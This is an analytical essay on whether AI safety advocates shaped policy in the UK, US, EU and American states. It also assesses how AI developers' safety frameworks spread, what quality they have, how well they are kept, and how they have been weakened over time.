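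The May meeting cannot have produced the taskforce, which already existed. Sunak also acknowledged the existential threat six days before the best-known warning about extinction, a single sentence signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, came out on 30 May. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) connects that warning with the panic among policymakers when Sunak announced the summit. The warning may have influenced the agenda, but the idea of a summit came first. Members of the European Parliament had called for a global summit in April, and on 27 May the Daily Mail's *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI* (2023) reported that Sunak's own MPs were pressing him to host an annual one.

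Private persuasion could have come earlier. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. Hassabis signed the extinction warning, so he might count as a safety advocate, but he also ran a company that Sunak's government might regulate. He could have sincerely feared catastrophe and still preferred that ministers think about future models rather than the ones he was selling. If company heads count as advocates, then advocates had excellent access to the prime minister; otherwise, the case that advocates influenced policy depends mainly on the people Sunak appointed.

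In June 2023 Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had argued in the Financial Times that April for slowing the race to build godlike AI. The taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who had signed both public warnings, and Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on keeping AI systems under human control. With these people in charge or advising, the institute unsurprisingly concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities. If Sunak had only wanted a modern image for his government, he could have appointed a cloud-computing executive. He was probably already worried about the danger and chose Hogarth for that reason, but the appointment doesn't show who had persuaded him.

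#### Sunak's other motives

Sunak also wanted Britain to have a leading part in the new technology. EM360Tech reported that his joint statement with the company heads described the country as "well-placed to lead" international discussion of safeguards. Two days later he met the head of Google's parent company and discussed Britain's position as a "science and technology superpower", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023). In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Gill called the invitation to world leaders a big move by the prime minister.

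Sunak's policy at home suggests that he was motivated more by status than by fear of extinction. If he had mainly feared extinction, he would have had reason to propose binding rules, but the Institute for Government quoted him as saying that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He hosted a summit and left companies alone, as a prime minister who mainly wanted status would. However, most of the leading developers were American, so even a frightened prime minister might have thought international agreement more useful than a British law. Britain still had no such law in September 2026, when the government's *Artificial intelligence update* listed no bill on frontier AI.

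The evidence that Britain needed safety advocates in order to host an AI summit is therefore weak. I think there is moderate evidence that they helped shape its agenda, since governments can easily hold AI summits about something else, and the later ones in Paris and New Delhi gave catastrophic risk much less attention. The appointments are strong evidence that advocates contributed to the institute's work.

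The origins of the Seoul commitments are clearer. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. A nonprofit now called METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had promoted such policies in 2023 and had worked with Anthropic on the idea. Before Bletchley, the British government had put the idea first on its list of topics for companies' safety policies. Governments worried about AI in general would be unlikely to come up with thresholds for dangerous abilities on their own, so this history is strong evidence that the movement supplied the content, though Anthropic employees helped to develop it and the companies had to agree to the final wording.

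### The White House: voluntary commitments and an executive order

On 21 July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, including for biological and cyber risks, and protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, a measure aimed at deepfakes and fraud rather than catastrophe. White House officials negotiated the text with the companies.

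The companies had little reason to refuse. A voluntary promise restricts a company less than a law does, and OpenAI had already brought in outside testers before it released GPT-4 that March. Biden's officials wanted a quick response to ChatGPT that did not need Congress. The testing and security promises match what safety researchers were asking for, but a company worried about its reputation or about theft might have offered them anyway. The evidence that the movement contributed to the commitments is weak.

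The strongest connection between safety advocates and these policies is through staff. Jason Matheny, who later headed the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help craft AI policy, according to documents in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan later became Biden's special adviser on AI.

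Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He noted that President Trump had also used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law under which Buchanan was hired, to recruit AI experts. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university each month. The newspaper observed that donors often support people who already agree with them. This is another example of selection, since the grants to CSET may have helped Buchanan's career without changing his opinions. They could still have affected policy by making someone with those opinions a more obvious candidate for the job.

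#### Who drafted the executive order

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 covered civil rights, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI, as well as safety. The parts that safety advocates cared about most were in Section 4, which directed the federal standards agency to develop guidelines for safe AI and required companies to report on the training, security and testing of the most powerful models.

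That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican opponent of the order, repeated the claim in a letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), but he cited Politico, so the article and the letter should count as one piece of evidence. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

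That reply is the best evidence in the case, because the spokesperson had good reason to play down RAND's role and still acknowledged that it had contributed. The week before the order, Matheny had told colleagues that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action about to appear, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. His statement deserves less weight, since a chief executive speaking to his own staff may exaggerate.

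Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The match shows that RAND and the White House agreed by September, but not who had convinced whom. The White House had announced in July that it was working on an order, and a RAND official who knew what was in the drafts could easily have recommended the same things in public.

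The evidence is strong that the movement contributed to section 4. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million that year for emerging technology, including work on risks from advanced AI. Matheny and Alstott both worked on such risks, so they count as members of the movement on the definition used here. However, RAND is much larger than the safety movement, and Cruz treated its part in the order as a service to big technology companies.

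Biden would probably have signed some order on AI without safety advocates. His administration had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and much of the 2023 order continued that work. A *Mission: Impossible* film with a murderous AI as the villain may also have influenced him. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched it and found more to worry about.

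#### Staff paid by philanthropists

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, as summarised in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's AI work with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers; his fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees that were writing AI rules.

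The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows nonprofits to pay for such staff. Critics cited by Politico objected that the fellows drew Congress's attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funder has a stake.

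Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which the Chronicle of Philanthropy describes as a pipeline that brings people who understand technology to offices that lack them. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to get started, and Good Ventures, a foundation funded by the same donors, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for their views, that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum, and that the host office decides what each fellow does. By the Washington Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones. A person close to Horizon said that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism, and a few have published essays against its warnings about AI.

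Horizon's reply addresses the charge that it gives fellows instructions, but a fellow can influence a busy senator without any. A young expert who thinks AI may kill everyone will probably mention this when asked for a list of priorities. On the other hand, a senator who requests an AI fellow has usually already decided to work on AI. Blumenthal's licensing proposal was the sort of thing safety advocates wanted, but his having a fellow is only weak evidence that the fellow influenced it. Comparing drafts from before and after the fellow arrived would provide better evidence.

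These placements also did not lead to a federal law on frontier models. Singer and Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, observed in October 2025 that Washington had largely declined to act. The fellows may have affected hearings, letters and the careers of people who later took permanent posts, but there is only weak evidence that they brought about any particular AI policy of this period. Technology companies had far more money for influencing policy. Five of them spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro.

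### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT. Its approach was to regulate AI systems according to their purpose. A system for grading exams would face strict rules because a bad grade can damage someone's life, while a system for recommending films would face few. This works badly for a model that can grade exams, recommend films and write malicious software. Over the next two and a half years, the treatment of such models changed several times:

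| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Draft from the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate | General-purpose systems not covered by default |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Some high-risk duties, with details to follow, for systems that people could use for high-risk purposes |
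| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Binding duties on developers of foundation models, such as assessing and reducing risks |
| November 2023 | Paper from France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct in place of binding rules for foundation models |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Transparency duties for all general-purpose models, and further duties for models with "systemic risk" |

The Council agreed to cover general-purpose AI within days of ChatGPT's release, but its negotiators had been working on such rules since the spring of 2022, so ChatGPT cannot explain how the subject entered the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute had asked for its inclusion in August 2021, in a position paper on the Commission's proposal. The claim that the institute influenced the act therefore passes the hoop test, but officials trying to classify a system with no fixed purpose could also have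 noticed the gap.

Events in 2023 connect the advocates to the Parliament more directly. That April, a group of MEPs working on the act answered the Future of Life Institute's open letter with one of their own. They shared some of its concerns and promised rules designed for foundation models, but did not endorse a pause. By then ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to such models. A group of prominent researchers, including Timnit Gebru, had also publicly urged the EU to cover general-purpose AI. They rejected the focus on extinction and were worried about biased and harmful products already in use.

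#### The fight over the final text

Companies lobbied against strict rules for models from early on. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) that Google and Microsoft had tried to keep general-purpose systems out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category. TIME reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In November 2023 the French government backed Mistral and the German government backed Aleph Alpha, both domestic developers, and the dispute nearly ended the negotiations.

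Spain, which then held the Council presidency, led the governments that wanted binding rules. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and Gary Marcus, an American AI critic, also campaigned for them. In the final agreement, the EU kept the rules but narrowed most of them to transparency requirements. Developers must supply technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

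The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Biden's order had set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, so the European rule covers smaller models too. Developers of models above the European threshold must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Some exemptions for open-source models do not apply above this threshold.

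The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that wants stricter regulation, praised the EU in its paper *The EU AI Act* for resisting strong lobbying against rules for models. It also listed gaps in the act. Developers evaluate their own models and check their own security. The AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules, can demand access to a model for an outside evaluation, but the act does not require one before a model is trained or released. The centre thought this adequate for the models of 2024 but dangerous for later ones.

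I think the EU would probably have regulated general-purpose models without the movement, since by mid-2023 the Parliament could hardly have passed an AI law that ignored the world's most famous AI product. Those rules might have concentrated on copyright, transparency and discrimination, with nothing extra for the models trained with the most computing power. Safety researchers had promoted computing power as a way to identify dangerous models, so the law's computing-power threshold is some evidence of their influence. But regulators also wanted a simple number, and the law's term "systemic risk" was already familiar from the EU's law on large online platforms. Overall, there is moderate evidence that the advocates contributed to the general-purpose rules.

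The evidence that safety advocates had influence is strong for the code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the act. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Bengio and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with roots in effective altruism, were among those responsible for the chapter on safety and security. Companies and civil society groups commented on successive drafts, so the chairs did not have full control over the text. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the act gave the Commission power to fine these developers from August 2026. The later delay to the high-risk rules did not remove these duties.

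### The American state laws

The public record clearly shows that safety advocates were involved in SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. An outside group can formally sponsor a bill there, which usually means it proposed the bill or helped write it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organisation had issued the warning about extinction; Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode AI; and Economic Security Project Action, whose main concern is concentrated economic power.

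The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts to recommend another approach. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began that January as a proposal on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, a few weeks after the experts reported, he added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Its sponsors again included Encode and Economic Security's California branch, joined this time by the Secure AI Project, another safety group. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

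Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, described the result as a lighter and more flexible approach. Singer was a lead writer of the experts' report, so he had a part in the process he was assessing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists many of the same reductions:

| Subject | SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | SB 53, as enacted |
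|---|---|---|
| Before training | Developer must have a safety plan, cybersecurity and a way to shut the model down | No duties before training |
| Shutdown | Full shutdown capability required | Dropped |
| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; developer must publish its assessment |
| Care | Developer must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Dropped; a large developer must follow its own published framework |
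| Outside audits | Every year | Dropped, after an earlier draft of SB 53 had included them for some systems |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud providers | Must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | Dropped |
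| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, chiefly staff who work on serious safety risks |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 sets much lower penalties than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of what the developer spent on computing power to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one. The maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power, and $100 million for one trained with $1 billion. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million. During drafting, legislators also narrowed the set of incidents developers must report and removed the attorney general's power to update the law's definitions. A state department instead recommends changes to the legislature.

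The sponsors kept a narrower but still substantial law. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their own staff use. Under the law, catastrophic risks involve harms such as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Companies choose their own methods, but they must follow the frameworks they publish.

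The sponsors got much less than they first asked for, but their influence should be judged against the law California would have had without them. Newsom commissioned the experts because of the bill he had vetoed, and the same senator and two of the same sponsors brought back a version he could accept. California might eventually have regulated frontier models anyway, since the companies are based there and Congress had not acted. It is much less likely that it would have passed a law on catastrophic risk in 2025. The evidence that advocates contributed to SB 53 is strong, and it is the best example from this period of a law they brought about rather than added to.

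Safety advocates helped determine SB 53's content, but Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the experts he convened and companies' objections explain most of the difference between the two bills. The part of SB 1047 that survived was also the easiest for companies to accept, because many had already promised to publish safety frameworks. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) reports that the state's first public summary of safety incidents and its first report on whistleblowers' disclosures are due by January 2027.

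#### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and Encode campaigned for it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 1047 inspired the act. The version the legislature passed banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

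Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act before she signed it in December 2025. Singer and Phillips-Robins had predicted that SB 53 might help the New York bill's supporters argue that their state should at least match California. SB 53 seems to have helped Hochul too, because she used it as the model for a milder law. The final maximum penalties were $1 million and $3 million, although New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

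There is strong evidence that the movement contributed to the RAISE Act, but some of the credit belongs to the people who had worked on SB 1047. Although that bill never became law, legislators in another state could work from its text. In Michigan, a Republican introduced a bill with similar transparency rules and outside audits, so the idea had some appeal beyond Democratic legislators.

Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. By then its legislators had the examples of two large states, and imitation or public concern could have produced the law without much local campaigning. So the timing alone is weak evidence that advocates in Illinois caused the law to pass. It is better evidence that the Californian campaign had effects outside California, though Illinois might have acted for its own reasons.

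## How far have safety practices spread among AI developers?

California and New York now have laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but publishing a framework is only the start of a safety practice. A promise to let outside experts test each model before release commits a developer to almost nothing if it says only "we may consult experts where appropriate." A developer could also make a strong promise and not keep it, or keep it for a year and then delete it. Researchers have now measured how many frameworks exist, how good they are, whether companies keep their promises and whether the promises last. The number of frameworks is the most encouraging of these results.

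### How many developers have a framework

Safety frameworks spread quickly in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), a survey of the research with advisers from 30 countries, counted at least twelve companies with frameworks that November, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) names twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The number then stopped growing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version of these documents, still covered twelve developers in September 2026.

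All twelve companies that have published frameworks for severe risks from advanced models had signed the Seoul commitments, in which they promised to publish one. Four companies have joined the original sixteen signatories since the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so 60% of the signatories have kept that promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI in China, Mistral in France, Inflection AI in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The other two, IBM and Samsung, published documents that METR does not count as frameworks of this kind. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

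The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the latest check on the leading developers and covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five of its nine companies had frameworks. The other four, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), had none. No company based in China or the European Union is among the twelve.

The total of twelve obscures this gap because it counts every company equally. Naver and Magic add as much to it as OpenAI does, although DeepSeek's lack of a framework probably matters more than whether either of them has one. But a company without a public framework may still take precautions. The institute's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for their dedicated safety teams, and Chinese law imposes its own duties. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must send their frameworks to the AI Office, so a count of public documents could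 miss some.

Other practices have spread less. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy on whistleblowing. None had run a controlled trial to test whether its current flagship model makes people better at causing serious harm. Almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests.

### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 25% if it covered the subject in part, and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than discretionary ones. The overall score is an average of four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

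Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores look low partly because the standard is so high. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and airlines and nuclear operators took decades to develop their methods.

A fairer comparison is with what other AI developers already promise. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap shows how little the developers have copied from one another. If two companies each adopted a different half of the recommended practices, for example, each would score 50%, but either could reach 100% by copying the other. The 54% is probably a little too high, because it uses the highest of twelve partly subjective scores on each criterion, which favors scores that were mistakenly generous.

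The gap is widest in governance, where the median score is 20% and a combination of the companies' best measures would score 75%. G42 has a committee of senior managers for AI risk, OpenAI has an advisory group that reviews test results, Anthropic has an executive responsible for its policy, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Most of the other companies promise nothing comparable. Companies can appoint a risk officer without new scientific research, so the technical difficulty of AI safety does little to justify this gap.

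Explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model is one practice that has spread widely, at least in writing. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% on it. But every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and hardly any described how they would look for dangers not already on their lists. None promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

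#### What the score leaves out

The scores rate written frameworks, so a company can do better or worse in practice than its score suggests. xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests. A company with careful staff but a vague framework would score too low.

The method also cannot show whether a promised process is effective. A developer gets credit for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is so high that a model would become dangerous before reaching it, and for hiring auditors even if they lack the expertise to find problems.

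A developer's score can depend heavily on which evidence is considered. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta's text was more explicit about how disasters might happen. AI Lab Watch, which also considered evidence such as safety research, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues also disclosed a conflict of interest, because SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

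### Whether companies do what they promised

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept their promises to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards for reporting flaws, and looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently, and the whole team settled disagreements.

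The average score was 53.3% in the preprint, which is used here, and 52% in the published conference version. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% and Apple lowest with 13.3%.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better, which would make the gap a selection effect. Their figures support this. Six of the seven July signatories are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 36.7%.

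The worst result was on protecting model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Companies averaged 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (One passage of the preprint gives 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit 17%.)

This result is weaker evidence of bad security than it looks, because an undisclosed practice scores zero. If ten of the sixteen companies protected their weights well but only three described how, only three would get credit. Security teams have good reasons to keep their practices private, and some signatories hardly develop models. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators on this commitment, so a company can evidently disclose something without helping thieves.

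Other parts of the scoring are too generous. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92.2%, but companies that make no audio or images passed automatically, and the eight that do averaged 83.9%. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The 53% is therefore not an estimate of how many promises the companies kept.

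Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | Quality of framework (Stelling and colleagues) | White House promises with public evidence (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83.3% |
| Meta | 21% | 66.7% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 20% | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 18% | 66.7% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43.4% |

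Companies with better frameworks also tended to score higher on keeping their promises to the White House. This doesn't show that good documents lead to good behaviour. Both studies give higher scores to companies that write a lot down, and Wang and colleagues accepted safety frameworks as evidence that promises were kept. The scores were therefore likely to agree somewhat, whatever the companies did in private.

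Some evidence more directly suggests that frameworks affect daily work. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through their own tests that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Frameworks are meant to prompt this kind of response. The evidence comes from the companies themselves, but they had little to gain by announcing that their products might be dangerous.

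The record on testing before use is weaker. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. That is too late if a model can do harm by attacking the company's own systems. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule its safety advisory group.

Outsiders can rarely check developers' safety practices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that external assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, and that no standardised external audits exist. Until there are such audits, researchers will mostly be measuring what companies choose to publish.

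### Whether the promises last

Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks to see how companies' commitments changed. Five of the twelve developers had only one version, and the other seven had twelve pairs of consecutive versions between them. Zhu checked each commitment in a pair's earlier version against the later one and called a change material if it altered what the commitment required, for instance its scope, the result that triggers it or who must act.

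The earlier versions contained 536 commitments, counting a commitment once for each pair of versions in which it appeared. About 43% of them became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had described one of its danger thresholds as a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. DeepMind announced that it had sharpened its thresholds, but the new version dropped the doubling and compared the pace only with "historical rates".

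Zhu reports that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments were of this kind. The share falls to about 48% if the 173 commitments that the companies added are included. Neither percentage accounts for importance, and a company could add ten minor duties while removing an important one.

Companies often did not say what they had changed. Zhu found that in their own accounts of their revisions, such as blog posts or lists of changes, companies omitted 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, they named the general subject but did not say what had changed or in which direction. Zhu calls the combined 64% the strict rate of silent revision. By that standard, 70% of weakened commitments were revised silently, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions.

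Zhu does not claim that companies hid the changes on purpose, since the staff who write announcements may be prouder of what they have added. Either way, an auditor who reads only the latest version will treat the weaker promise as the original.

The main limitation is that language models did most of the coding, under Zhu's direction, and no other human checked it independently. The models came from Anthropic, whose frameworks were among those studied. When two different Anthropic models coded a sample, their coding broadly matched Zhu's on whether commitments had weakened, but matched less well on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The 64% figure is therefore less reliable than the finding that existing commitments mostly became weaker.

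Relaxing a safety rule can be justified, as it was with the recombinant DNA guidelines, but AI developers can't point to a similar safety record. They loosened their rules while their models were becoming more dangerous, at least in computer security. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and could write working attacks on them without human guidance.

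#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known change came in February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the earlier policy, the company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Under the new version, it would only consider a pause, and its decision would depend on those competitors. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

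According to Zhu, Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened promises that bound only itself. The usual argument is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and build the dangerous model anyway. A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed an option to slow or pause development, provided that leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped at the same time and could verify it.

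The argument has some force, since a pause by one company might delay a dangerous technology by only a few months. But the condition about being ahead makes the pledge much weaker. At most one developer can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every company adopted Anthropic's condition, the pledge would bind at most one of them, and none in a close race, when companies are most likely to cut corners.

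One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic too much of the blame by saying that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Before 2026, OpenAI had already revised its framework to let it weaken its requirements if competitors did not match them. The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped its commitments to pause and that Meta had weakened its own. This kind of escape clause, which companies can copy as easily as a safeguard, has spread to four of the leading developers.

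Version 3.0 also added 26 commitments, and reviewers credited the policy for promising outside audits. They still gave Anthropic's framework a B−, the best grade among the nine companies. But Anthropic's account of the revision entirely omitted 27 of the 86 material changes that Zhu found, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had published marked-up copies showing every edit for five other revisions, but not for this one, its largest. METR's *Published company policies* lists four more versions since then, so even a careful reader may struggle to know what Anthropic currently promises.

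### Changes in the overall grades

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most recent attempt to grade companies repeatedly on broadly the same standard. Seven reviewers graded evidence in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, and the institute averaged their grades. Its previous edition, from December 2025, covered eight of the same nine companies:

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
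|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Four companies' grades fell, three stayed the same and one rose. Reviewers noted that Meta had run more tests and published a more detailed framework. For the first time since the first edition, xAI did not answer the institute's survey, and reviewers criticised the company over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of children.

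Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the institute gives it a C+ in one place in its text. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so some companies may have lost marks for things the previous edition did not cover.

The graders may also be harsher than other experts would be, because the Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation and one reviewer founded Encode, which sponsored both of California's frontier AI bills. But consistently harsh grades can still show whether the weaker companies are catching up with the stronger ones, as they should if good practices are spreading. Of the five companies that had a D or D− in December, only Meta improved, while Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell further behind Anthropic. Six months may be too short, though,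 for a company that starts a serious testing programme to have anything to publish.

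## Did government policy cause that spread?

All twelve developers with safety frameworks had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one, so it is tempting to give governments the credit. But the idea came partly from safety researchers, and three companies had adopted it before they made that promise. Companies also had business reasons to reassure their customers. These explanations predict different adopters and different dates:

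| Explanation | Who should adopt | When |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy | Companies that a government has asked or ordered to do so | Close to a government deadline |
| Safety-minded staff and evaluators | Companies that employ such people or work with them | When the staff finish the work, even if no government has asked |
| Incidents and commercial interest | Companies that have had an incident or sell to cautious customers | Soon after an incident, or when customers start asking |

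### The order of adoption

| Date | What companies published | What governments had done |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's framework | White House commitments in July; no law |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's framework | Bletchley summit in November; no law |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's framework | Seoul summit a few days later; no law |
| Rest of 2024 | Frameworks from Magic and Naver | Seoul commitments; EU AI Act in force, but not its duties for general-purpose models |
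| Early 2025 | Frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI | Seoul deadline in February; EU duties still months away |
| July 2025 onwards | No framework from a new developer | EU code in July 2025, EU duties in August, SB 53 in January 2026 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's compliance document | SB 53 about to take effect |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's compliance document | SB 53 and the EU duties in force |

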